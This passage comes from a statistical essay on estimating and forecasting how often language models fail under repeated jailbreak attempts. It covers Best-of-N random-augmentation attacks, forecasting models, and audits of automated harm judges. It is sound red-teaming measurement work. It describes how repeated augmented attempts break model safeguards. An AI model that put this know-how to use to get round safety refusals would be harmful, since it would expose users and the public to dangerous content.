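### The bias of stopping at the first failure

Testers sometimes save money by moving to the next request as soon as one attempt fails. If the first failure comes at attempt n, 1/n looks like a natural estimate of the per-request failure rate, but it is much too high on average. For a true rate p, its average is

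p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

Suppose a tester tries independent random augmentations of a prompt until one causes a failure, then estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of attempts. This estimate is too high on average, at 10.8% for a true rate of 3%. In 3% of runs the first attempt fails and the estimate is 100%, which contributes 3 percentage points to the average. Runs that first fail on later attempts contribute the other 7.8 points. The relative error grows as failures become rarer. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, roughly seven times the true rate.

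When each run stops at its first failure, dividing total failures by total attempts underestimates the average failure rate across requests, because the requests that fail most often get the fewest attempts. Suppose half the requests fail on 10% of attempts and the other half on 1%. Weighting every request equally gives a per-attempt failure rate of 5.5%. But runs take 10 attempts on average for the first group and 100 for the second, so the pooled rate is about 1.8%.

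If a run stops at its first failure, the only unbiased estimate of p is 1 if the first attempt failed and 0 otherwise, which ignores every later attempt. If the run continues until the second failure, at attempt n, then 1/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate. Making a fixed number of attempts per request is simpler and also provides the data to estimate ρ.

### The interval around 78%

Early stopping does not bias the share of requests that fail within the full budget. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 124 of 159 requests within 10,000 attempts, or 78%. The Wilson interval for the failure rate on other requests of the same kind is about 71% to 84%. The paper's error bars omit this uncertainty because its bootstrap resamples attempts on the same 159 requests.

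Each request contributes a single yes or no to this figure, so the sample size is 159 even though the experiment allowed up to 1.6 million attempts. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly 640 requests.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

Much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests cancels when two models face the same ones. For models A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

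The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same requests, as the models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* did.

Suppose model A is the one in the running example and model B, a later version, fails on 2.0% of attempts with the same ρ. If the two models are tested on different requests, the standard error of the one-point difference is 0.52 points and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 2.0 points. If they are tested on the same requests, and their failure rates on each request have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.29 points and the interval is 0.4 to 1.6 points. With the same number of attempts, only the test with shared requests shows a clear improvement.

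The tester calculates the standard error of the average difference by subtracting B's failure rate from A's for each request, taking the standard deviation of the 200 differences and dividing it by √200. This requires the results for each request, so two published averages with their standard errors are not enough.

The tester can also send both models the same augmented texts, so that neither model gets more damaging edits by chance. The gain will be small if most failures come from the randomness of the replies, but sharing the texts takes no extra work, and the per-request differences already account for it. The texts have to come from the original random draw, not just from those on which model A failed.

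Extra augmentations reduce the error more when the comparison is paired. Pairing cancels the shared difficulty of the requests, so the randomness of individual attempts makes up more of the remaining error. In the example, going from 50 to 200 augmentations per request lowers the standard error of model A's failure rate from 0.40 to 0.37 points, but it lowers the standard error of the paired difference from 0.29 to 0.22 points.

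Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did, across many tests of ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to count as significant. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

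An N-attempt failure rate records whether a model fails at least once on each request, so only requests on which exactly one of two models fails contribute to the difference between their rates. For example, if both models fail on 60 of 200 requests, neither fails on 110, only A fails on 22 and only B fails on 8, their failure rates are 41% and 34%. The interval for the difference is −2.5 to 16.5 points if the pairing is ignored, and 1.7 to 12.3 points if it is used. When the models disagree on only a few requests, an exact binomial test on how those requests split is safer than a normal approximation.

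Paired data can still leave two models indistinguishable. Zhou, Wen and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with its neighbour on the same 99 problems. In 12 of the 15 pairs, they could not tell which model was better.

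## Statistical models that predict failures at larger budgets

Ten thousand attempts at each of several hundred requests cost more than most testers will pay, so they may instead make 100 attempts at each and use the results to predict what the larger test would find. The prediction depends mainly on the requests whose failure rates the smaller test measures least accurately. With 100 attempts, testers can hardly distinguish a request that fails on 0.1% of attempts from one that fails on 0.01%, because both will usually show no failures. Within 1,000 attempts, however, the first has a 63% chance of failing at least once and the second only about 10%.

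Precision matters little when estimating high failure rates. A request that fails on 5% of attempts will almost certainly fail at least once in 100 attempts, and so will one that fails on 50%. Every forecast for a larger budget therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how many requests have failure rates close to zero.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

Hughes and colleagues forecast by fitting a curve. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* they found that the N-attempt failure rate, ASR, roughly followed

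−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model and type of input. With logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line, which they extended to larger N. Their forecasts missed the measured rates by 4.6 percentage points on average. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, the share of requests that have not failed yet. The formula then means that this unbroken share falls as a power of N. The curves came from the bootstrap that probably overstates failure rates at intermediate N, so a and b are likely to be somewhat off as well.

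*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains that the power law comes from averaging over requests that differ in how often they fail. For a single request, the chance of no failure in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law. Suppose, though, that half of the requests fail on 10% of attempts, a quarter on 1%, an eighth on 0.1% and so on. The share of requests that have not yet failed falls exponentially within each group, but each group takes about ten times as many attempts to fail as the one before. Across all groups, 33% of requests have not failed after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. The share halves with every tenfold increase in N, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

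The paper proves that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of the per-request failure rates is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. A uniform distribution starting at zero gives an exponent of 1. If every rate lies above some positive minimum, the average eventually falls exponentially.

The data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fit this account. Individual requests followed exponential curves on every model, and on most models the rates clustered near zero, as the theorem requires. Llama 3 8B was the exception: the share of requests that had not yet jailbroken it fell faster than any power law. The paper explains this by saying that every request jailbroke that model within the budget. That fits only loosely with the 94% attack success rate that Hughes and colleagues reported for a Llama model of that size.

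The paper offers two conjectures for why the rates cluster in this way. Benchmark builders may aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write about data that show a neat pattern. If the first is right, the exponent describes the set of requests as much as the model.

### The Beta-binomial method

In January 2026 Feng and colleagues replaced the fitted line with a model of the rates themselves. They assume that per-request failure rates follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), and α sets its shape near zero. If the tester makes n attempts at each of R requests and request i fails kᵢ times, the log-likelihood of α and β is, up to a constant,

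Σ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − R × log B(α, β).

Here B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. A standard optimiser finds the α and β that maximise the likelihood. Under this likelihood, a request with no failures is evidence of a low failure rate, but its rate is not fixed at zero.

Averaging (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution gives the forecast. For large N it simplifies to

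ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

so the exponent of the power law is α. A second version, the anchored estimator, starts from the failure rate that the tester measured at n attempts and uses the model only for the slope:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The running example of the previous section, with a mean failure rate of 3% and ρ = 1/11, corresponds to a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 9.7. Its N-attempt failure rate is 43% at 50 attempts, 52% at 100 and 75% at 1,000. If every request failed at the average rate of 3%, it would be 95% at 100 attempts. The actual rate rises more slowly because about 27% of requests have failure rates below 0.1%. Multiplying the 48% of requests still unbroken at 100 attempts by (1/10)^0.3, or 0.50, leaves 24% unbroken at 1,000, so the forecast failure rate is 76%. This is one point too high because the large-N formula is slightly inaccurate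 at 100 attempts.

Substituting each observed rate k/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N does far worse. It treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as one that will never fail and a request with a single failure as almost certain to fail within 1,000, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is still about 52%.

Feng and colleagues used that simple calculation as their baseline. They tested 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used a random 100 of those attempts per request to forecast the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The anchored estimator's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, and a later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for the same budgets, but 1.66 and 12.04 match the table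 of individual results.

Only four of the 12 combinations used random text edits, and on those the average error was 2.8 points for the anchored estimator and 19.0 for the baseline. The anchored estimator's largest error among the four was on GPT-4.1-mini, where it forecast 82.5% from one judge's verdicts and the measured rate was 88.6%. Several of the other combinations already had rates close to 100%, which left little room for forecasting error. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. Any method that allows for unseen failures will also look good against the baseline, but the anchored estimator beat a stronger method, the straight-line fit of Hughes and colleagues, in most settings.

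The method needs little data. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting to 40 raised it to 2.9. With the total fixed at 8,000 attempts, spreading them over 40, 80 or 159 requests made little difference.

The suggested confidence interval is too narrow for claims about other requests, though, because it includes the error in α but not the error in the anchor. In the running example with 200 requests, the 52% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and half of that error carries over to the forecast.

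Feng and colleagues also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given failure rate. In one test with random edits, they predicted that 95% of requests would fail within 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. But the estimate depends on 1/α, so it becomes unstable when α is small. In the running example, the anchored formula predicts a 90% failure rate after about 18,000 attempts. If the fit had returned 0.25 for α, the prediction would be 52,000, and with 0.35 it would be 9,000. A small α means that failures accumulate slowly with N, but the paper's verbal explanation has this reversed.

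### Biased fits and where to spend attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had used the same likelihood a few months earlier in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, which covered both harmful requests and tests of ability. They set out to explain why forecasts from small samples were so poor.

They found several faults in fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but these points all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. A more basic problem is that the power law holds only for large N. At small N other terms can dominate, and the regression then extrapolates the wrong slope. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

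*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proposed a different fit, which sorts the observed rates into bins and matches a Beta distribution to the number in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, show that this fit is also biased. They drew 10,000 true rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 100 attempts at each. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, so its forecasts for large N were too low. Fitting the Beta-binomial likelihood directly to the unbinned counts removed most of the distortion.

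Their second proposal concerns which request to try next. Separating a 25% failure rate from a 75% one is wasted effort when forecasting the rate at N attempts. For a simple estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts at a request is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2N). The most useful requests for a 1,000-attempt forecast are therefore those that fail about once in 2,000 attempts. Nobody knows in advance which these are, so the proposed rule sends each new attempt to the request with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the request with the fewest attempts.

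Using earlier results to choose which request to try next distorts simple averages but not this likelihood, because the rule uses only results that the likelihood already includes. The full method gave the most accurate forecasts on mathematics, programming and harmful-request data. It is unclear how much the sampling rule contributed, because Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate its benefit on the real data. The large gains appeared in simulations, for example with many easy problems and a few very hard ones. A drawback in safety tests is that the rule favours requests with the fewest failures, so once every other request has failed, those that never fail use up the rest of the budget. The supporting proof assumes that every rate is above zero.

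### Exponential crossover or drifting exponent

A Beta distribution fixes the exponent for all large N. Two papers from 2026 dispute that the exponent stays fixed, for different reasons.

In March, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the unbroken share can switch from a power law to exponential decay. Their formula for large N is

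1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

with constants C, ν and μ. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request fails on, say, 1% of attempts, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential factor takes over within a few hundred attempts. Halder and colleagues derive both regimes from a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a stronger attack acts like a stronger magnetic field.

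Their experiments used optimised attack text and repeated replies, not random edits. Without the attack text, the share of requests that had not yet broken the model fell slowly, as a power law would. With it, the curves for open models bent downwards. A strong attack may well raise the failure rate of even the hardest request, but that doesn't mean light typos do the same.

In September, Biroli offered another interpretation. In his model, every request has its own fixed barrier against an unsafe reply, each augmentation adds a random barrier, and the chance of failure falls exponentially with the combined height of the two barriers. When each augmentation gets one reply, only the average chance of failure over augmentations matters. The per-request failure rates then approximately follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

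Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p. Very hard requests, those with p near zero, are therefore rarer than a Beta distribution implies. As a result, the local exponent (the slope of the unbroken share on logarithmic scales) keeps rising with the number of attempts, N. On Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. Under a stricter judge it rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

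Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the finite size of the test set. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly failed, the unbroken share is the hardest request's chance of having no failure, divided by the number of requests. This falls exponentially whatever the wider population looks like. On Qwen 2.5 3B, with 400 requests, the hardest one failed on about 0.9% of attempts according to the main judge, and the crossover came after roughly 111 attempts (1/0.009). It came earlier when Biroli drew smaller random subsets of the requests.

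This explains his own data well. It does not refute Halder and colleagues, since he did not repeat their experiments and describes the crossover only as consistent with a finite set. The two accounts differ on whether a larger set would contain even harder requests. A judge's false alarms can also produce a floor in the data, because they would make even a perfectly safe request appear to fail.

### Biroli's forecasts to 10,000 augmentations

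Besides the 10,000-attempt runs on the two Qwen models, Biroli collected a crossed grid for the same 400 requests from the public AdvBench collection, with 100 augmentations of each request and 300 replies to each augmentation, all at temperature 1. The long runs used new augmentations, with one reply to each. Three other models had smaller grids of 100 requests and no long run.

He fitted the log-normal model, a Beta distribution and a power law to the grid and compared their forecasts for budgets between 100 and 10,000 with the results of the long run. The table gives his average logarithmic errors as factors. A factor of 1.22 means the forecast of the unbroken share was typically 22% too high or about 18% too low.

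| Model and verdicts | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, main judge | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, stricter judge | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, main judge | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, stricter judge | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal model was the most accurate in every row. It also did better than the Beta distribution when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and forecast the other half, and in a shorter run on 200 HarmBench requests.

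Expressing forecast errors as factors can make small differences look large. In the first row, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only where fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken. At that level, a factor of two in the unbroken share is the difference between failure rates of 99.9% and 99.95%. Because these errors are factors, they are not comparable with the 1.66-point error of Feng and colleagues.

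The log-normal fit used all 300 replies to each of the 100 augmentations. That is 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the long run it predicted. Biroli shows that the law extrapolates, but not that using it would save a tester money.

The largest gap in the evidence is for text edits. The 10,000-augmentation check used noise inside the model instead, and Biroli tested character edits only up to 100 augmentations, on 100 requests and one model. The log-normal form described those character-edit results well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, but it was fitted to them rather than used to forecast them. All five models were open and had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and every request was in English.

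The 10,000-attempt results from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* offer a rough check of Biroli's view for text edits. On GPT-4o, the unbroken share fell from 51% at 100 attempts to 26% at 1,000 and 11% at 10,000, first by a factor of about 2.0 and then by about 2.4. The second factor was larger on five of the six models, as expected if the exponent rises, but smaller on Claude 3 Opus. This is weak support, because there were only 159 requests and the intermediate rates are in doubt.

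### What breaks a forecast

Both the Beta and the log-normal model imply that every request eventually fails, which won't hold for a product with a filter that blocks certain requests outright. Feng and colleagues give an extension in which a share π of requests never fails, so the N-attempt rate levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because a request that never fails and one that fails once in 100,000 attempts look the same in any test of practical size. About a tenth of the requests in Biroli's long runs never failed when both judges had to agree, and the data don't show which of these could never fail.

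Models that fit the observed data equally well can make different predictions at larger budgets. The table compares three populations of requests with the same 3% per-attempt failure rate and the same 100-attempt failure rate. The first is the running example. In the second, 30% of requests never fail, and the failure rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.67 and β = 14.96. In the third, failure rates are log-normal, with a median of 0.7% and a standard deviation of 1.77 in the natural logarithm of the rate.

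| Population | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 20% | 43% | 52% | 75% | 88% |
| 30% never fail, others Beta | 20% | 44% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Log-normal | 16% | 40% | 52% | 88% | 99% |

Up to 100 attempts, the three models' predictions never differ by more than about five percentage points. A rate measured on 200 requests has a standard error of about three points, so a test of that size could easily fail to distinguish the models. Their predictions are 22 points apart at 1,000 attempts and 30 points apart at 10,000. A tester can fit all three models and publish the range of their forecasts, which reflects the uncertainty better than a narrow interval from one model.

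Another useful check is to fit the model to the first ten attempts at each request and see whether it predicts the failure rate at 100 attempts. There is no reason to trust a model's prediction for 1,000 attempts if it fails this check. Passing is weaker evidence, because the rise in the failure rate from 100 to 1,000 attempts depends on requests that have rarely failed in the first 100.

A judge's false alarms distort the results more as N grows. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of safe replies at random, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 95% of requests within 1,000 attempts. The statistical model may predict that figure accurately, even though all of those failures are the judge's errors.

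Forecasts also apply only to the conditions that produced the data. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge. On Llama 3.1 8B with random edits, the fitted α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. At these values, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 15% of the unbroken requests still unbroken with the first judge and 29% with the second. A new temperature, a different strength of edit or a model update requires a new fit.

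### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A budget can grow through new messages as well as through more attempts at the same requests. Some of the new messages a deployed model receives are more likely to cause a failure than any in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how likely the worst of these are to cause one. Their forecast depends most on the messages where failure is most likely, whereas the N-attempt failure rate depends most on the hardest requests, where failure is least likely.

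Jones and colleagues give each test query a failure probability p, even if no sampled reply to it was unsafe. When the failure is a specific unsafe sentence, they compute p from the model's word probabilities without any sampling. They take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

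In practice, if p is the failure probability of the worst query, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

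Jones and colleagues tested this method with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous substances, 100,000 for each, mostly on Claude models from 2024 that have since been replaced. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for an alternative method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The alternative's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Fitting all the scores makes the shape of the tail depend mostly on the many ordinary queries rather than the few dangerous ones.

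The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure of harm, so a smaller test sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail on more than half of its replies.

With only ten data points, a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different line. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't hold when people adapt to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues did not test random edits, but a tester could use augmented copies of a request as the queries, since they are independent draws from a known distribution. The tester could then forecast how reliably the worst copy in a much larger batch would fail.

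## Human audits of automated judges

A test with thousands of attempts produces more replies than people can read, so testers usually use an automated judge to classify them. The judge flags some safe replies by mistake and misses some real failures. Even low error rates can badly distort an N-attempt failure rate while barely changing the per-attempt rate.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, at random. If a model never fails on a given request, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is 1 − 0.995^N, which is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. Missed failures matter much less, because with 100 attempts per request, a judge that catches 90% of real failures finds about as many requests the model fails on as a perfect judge would with 90 attempts.

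The table shows the results of applying a judge with both of these error rates to the running example, where 3% of attempts fail and the per-request failure rates follow a Beta distribution.

| Attempts per request | Chance of a false flag on a request that never fails | True failure rate, running example | Failure rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 22% |
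| 100 | 39% | 52% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 75% | 99.8% |

### Correcting the per-attempt rate

Let a be the true per-attempt failure rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it flags. Real failures make up a share a of the attempts and safe replies the remaining 1 − a, so the expected measured rate is, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it,

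E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Collecting the terms in a gives E(ASR) − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × a, and therefore

a = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge flags 3.0% of attempts, the corrected rate is (3.0% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 2.8%. The correction is small because the two errors partly cancel. In 10,000 attempts, about 49 of the 300 flags are false, but the judge misses about 28 real failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

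The errors cancel when the true rate a equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 4.8% for this judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected rate overestimates a below that point and underestimates it above. The bias can be large for a very safe model. If the true rate is 0.1%, the uncorrected rate will be about 0.6%.

The formula does not apply directly to N-attempt rates. If every request has the same FPR and the judge has no false negatives, the measured share of unbroken requests is the true share multiplied by (1 − FPR)^N, so a tester could divide by that factor. In the 100-attempt row of the table, this corrects the measured failure rate from 70% to 51%, close to the true 52%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed FPR. Assuming 0.4% gives 55%, and assuming 0.6% gives 46%. At 1,000 attempts, the division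 multiplies any error in the measured share by 150.

### Intervals that include the judge's errors

To estimate the TPR and FPR, people have to label some of the replies that the judge scored. Lee and colleagues give an interval that covers the uncertainty in these labels as well as in the test. In the notation above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[V + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

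where V is the variance of the measured rate, m₀ is the number of safe replies that people labelled, and m₁ is the number of real failures they labelled. Lee and colleagues assume independent observations when they calculate V, but a tester can use the clustered variance instead.

In the running example, the clustered standard error of the measured rate is 0.40 percentage points. With labels for 1,000 safe replies and 100 failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.52 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 3.8%. Knowing the judge's error rates exactly would lower that standard error only to 0.45 points.

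When failures are rare, a² is tiny, so uncertainty about the FPR matters much more than uncertainty about the TPR. In this example, the estimate is most precise with about eight labelled safe replies for every labelled failure. Lee and colleagues choose the ratio after a small pilot, for example with ten replies of each kind. A judge with an FPR of 0.5% would flag none of ten safe replies 95% of the time, so a safety test needs a larger pilot.

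The correction also requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the labelled replies as in the test. This may not hold if testers measure the rates on one model's replies and reuse them for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied such reuse on exam questions. For biology answers, one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. The correction divides by this difference, so when the difference is close to zero, a slight error in estimating it causes a large error in the corrected result. In one comparison, reusing the error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

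A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make a comparison between them misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false flags on one system and misses more failures on the other. They also cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

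A safer method, PPI++, starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own replies. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all replies and its flag rate on the sample. Fiedler found that the method's confidence intervals stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage in simulations where the shared correction failed. The method requires new human labels for every model.

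### Four judges against more than 6,000 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares automated and human judgements of replies from safety tests. The experiments used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The replies came from repeated random augmentation with up to 10,000 attempts per request, plain resampling, and three methods that search for text that makes a model fail.

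A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the replies, and people labelled only replies it flagged. They saw the original request and rated each reply for willingness to comply, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. A reply with useless instructions could still count as harmful because the scale didn't measure usefulness. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether replies were harmful.

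The paper's abstract gives 6,642 labels, while the introduction gives 6,442. The two rounds of labelling covered 2,370 and 4,272 replies, which add up to the abstract's figure. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. It says elsewhere that replies became less common as the harm rating rose, so probably only 22% of the first judge's flags were right.

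Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3) then scored a subset of 2,746 replies, half of which people had judged harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27B Gemma model. Changing a judge's cut-off score did not help much, because harmful and harmless replies received similar scores.

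Judges that do no better than chance in this audit may still be accurate on ordinary test data, where most replies are plain refusals that are easy to judge. The screening removed nearly all of these refusals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are real failures, and a judge flags all of them plus 350 safe replies. Only 22% of its flags are right, but it has classified 96.5% of the safe replies correctly. The audit measures how judges perform on difficult replies. It cannot show how many failures the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed.

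The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the paper's highlighted example, this correction moved repeated random augmentation from the highest success rate of all the methods to the lowest. Random augmentation is especially prone to false flags because it produces many replies per request.

Multiplying a per-attempt rate by the judge's precision gives the share of attempts that the judge flagged correctly. This is a lower bound on the true rate because it leaves out failures the judge missed. In the running example, it is 2.5%, while the true rate is 2.8%.

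For an N-attempt rate, the multiplication makes sense if each broken request has a single flag, as when a run stops at the first flag. If a request has several flags, the chance that at least one is right is higher. At a precision of 22%, ten independent flags have a 92% chance of including at least one real failure. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. But flags on the same request may all be wrong for the same reason.

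### A blind audit that included unflagged replies

Biroli labelled 500 replies, both flagged and unflagged, from the 10,000-attempt run on Qwen 2.5 3B without seeing the judges' verdicts. The main judge was Granite Guardian, and the stricter one was the HarmBench classifier. He counted a reply as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in degraded form, and excluded 37 replies as unclear.

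| Judges' verdicts | Replies in the whole run | Harmful replies in the labelled sample | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 88% |
| Only the main judge, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 2% |
| Only the main judge, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 12% |
| Only the stricter judge | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 73% |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 3% |

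After weighting each group by its size, Biroli estimates that 14% of the replies the main judge flagged were harmful (interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% for the stricter judge (interval 70% to 86%). Of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, the main judge flagged 85% and the stricter judge 30%.

Those catch rates leave out harmful replies that neither judge flagged. In the unflagged sample, 3% of replies were harmful. Because the unflagged group is so large, this implies about 119,000 harmful replies, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge flagged. On that estimate, the main judge caught about 17% of all failures and the stricter judge 6%. The estimate depends on three replies, and the interval for the harmful share of the unflagged group runs from 1% to 9%. Even at 1%, the main judge would have caught only about a third of the failures. A few labelling mistakes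 could also account for the result, because a person who wrongly marked 3% of safe replies as harmful would produce the same count.

Taken at face value, these figures imply a true per-attempt rate of about 3.7%, close to the main judge's 4.4%. Six in seven of the judge's flags were wrong, but the failures it missed nearly cancelled them out. A plausible per-attempt rate is therefore not evidence that individual verdicts are reliable.

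The audit also shows that the false-positive rate varies between requests. Biroli's statistical model included a constant false-positive rate, with a fitted value of about 0.3%. On the 20 hardest requests, however, the main judge flagged about 1.4% of replies, almost all of them wrongly. These requests determine the N-attempt rate when N is large. The main judge flagged replies to every request in this run, but for the hardest requests most or all of those flags were probably wrong. A correction that assumes the same false-positive rate for all requests would not remove these errors.

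Misspelled requests may lead to different replies than the internal noise in this run did, and so to different judging errors.

### Manual review and early stopping

For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues first used automatic filters to remove common types of false flag. The filters rejected replies of 50 words or fewer, replies that differed from the request by no more than eight words, and replies with phrases suggesting that the model was trying to decode a hidden message. The researchers then reviewed the remaining flagged replies by hand and reclassified the false ones.

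Human review protects the results from false flags but introduces a different error. Each run stopped at its first flag, so when a reviewer rejected that flag, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full 10,000 attempts. This makes the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off when the number of attempts is large. Hughes and colleagues warn that this plateau wrongly suggests a limit on how many requests can be broken, and propose continuing such runs from where they stopped.

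The effect can be large for requests that rarely fail. Suppose a request fails on 0.1% of attempts and the judge flags 0.5% of safe replies. The first flag is then false about 83% of the time, and if the run ends there, reviewers will classify the request as unbroken, although 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a real failure. The filters in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* made early false flags less common, but its final failure rates are probably still somewhat too low for this reason.

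### What each remedy misses

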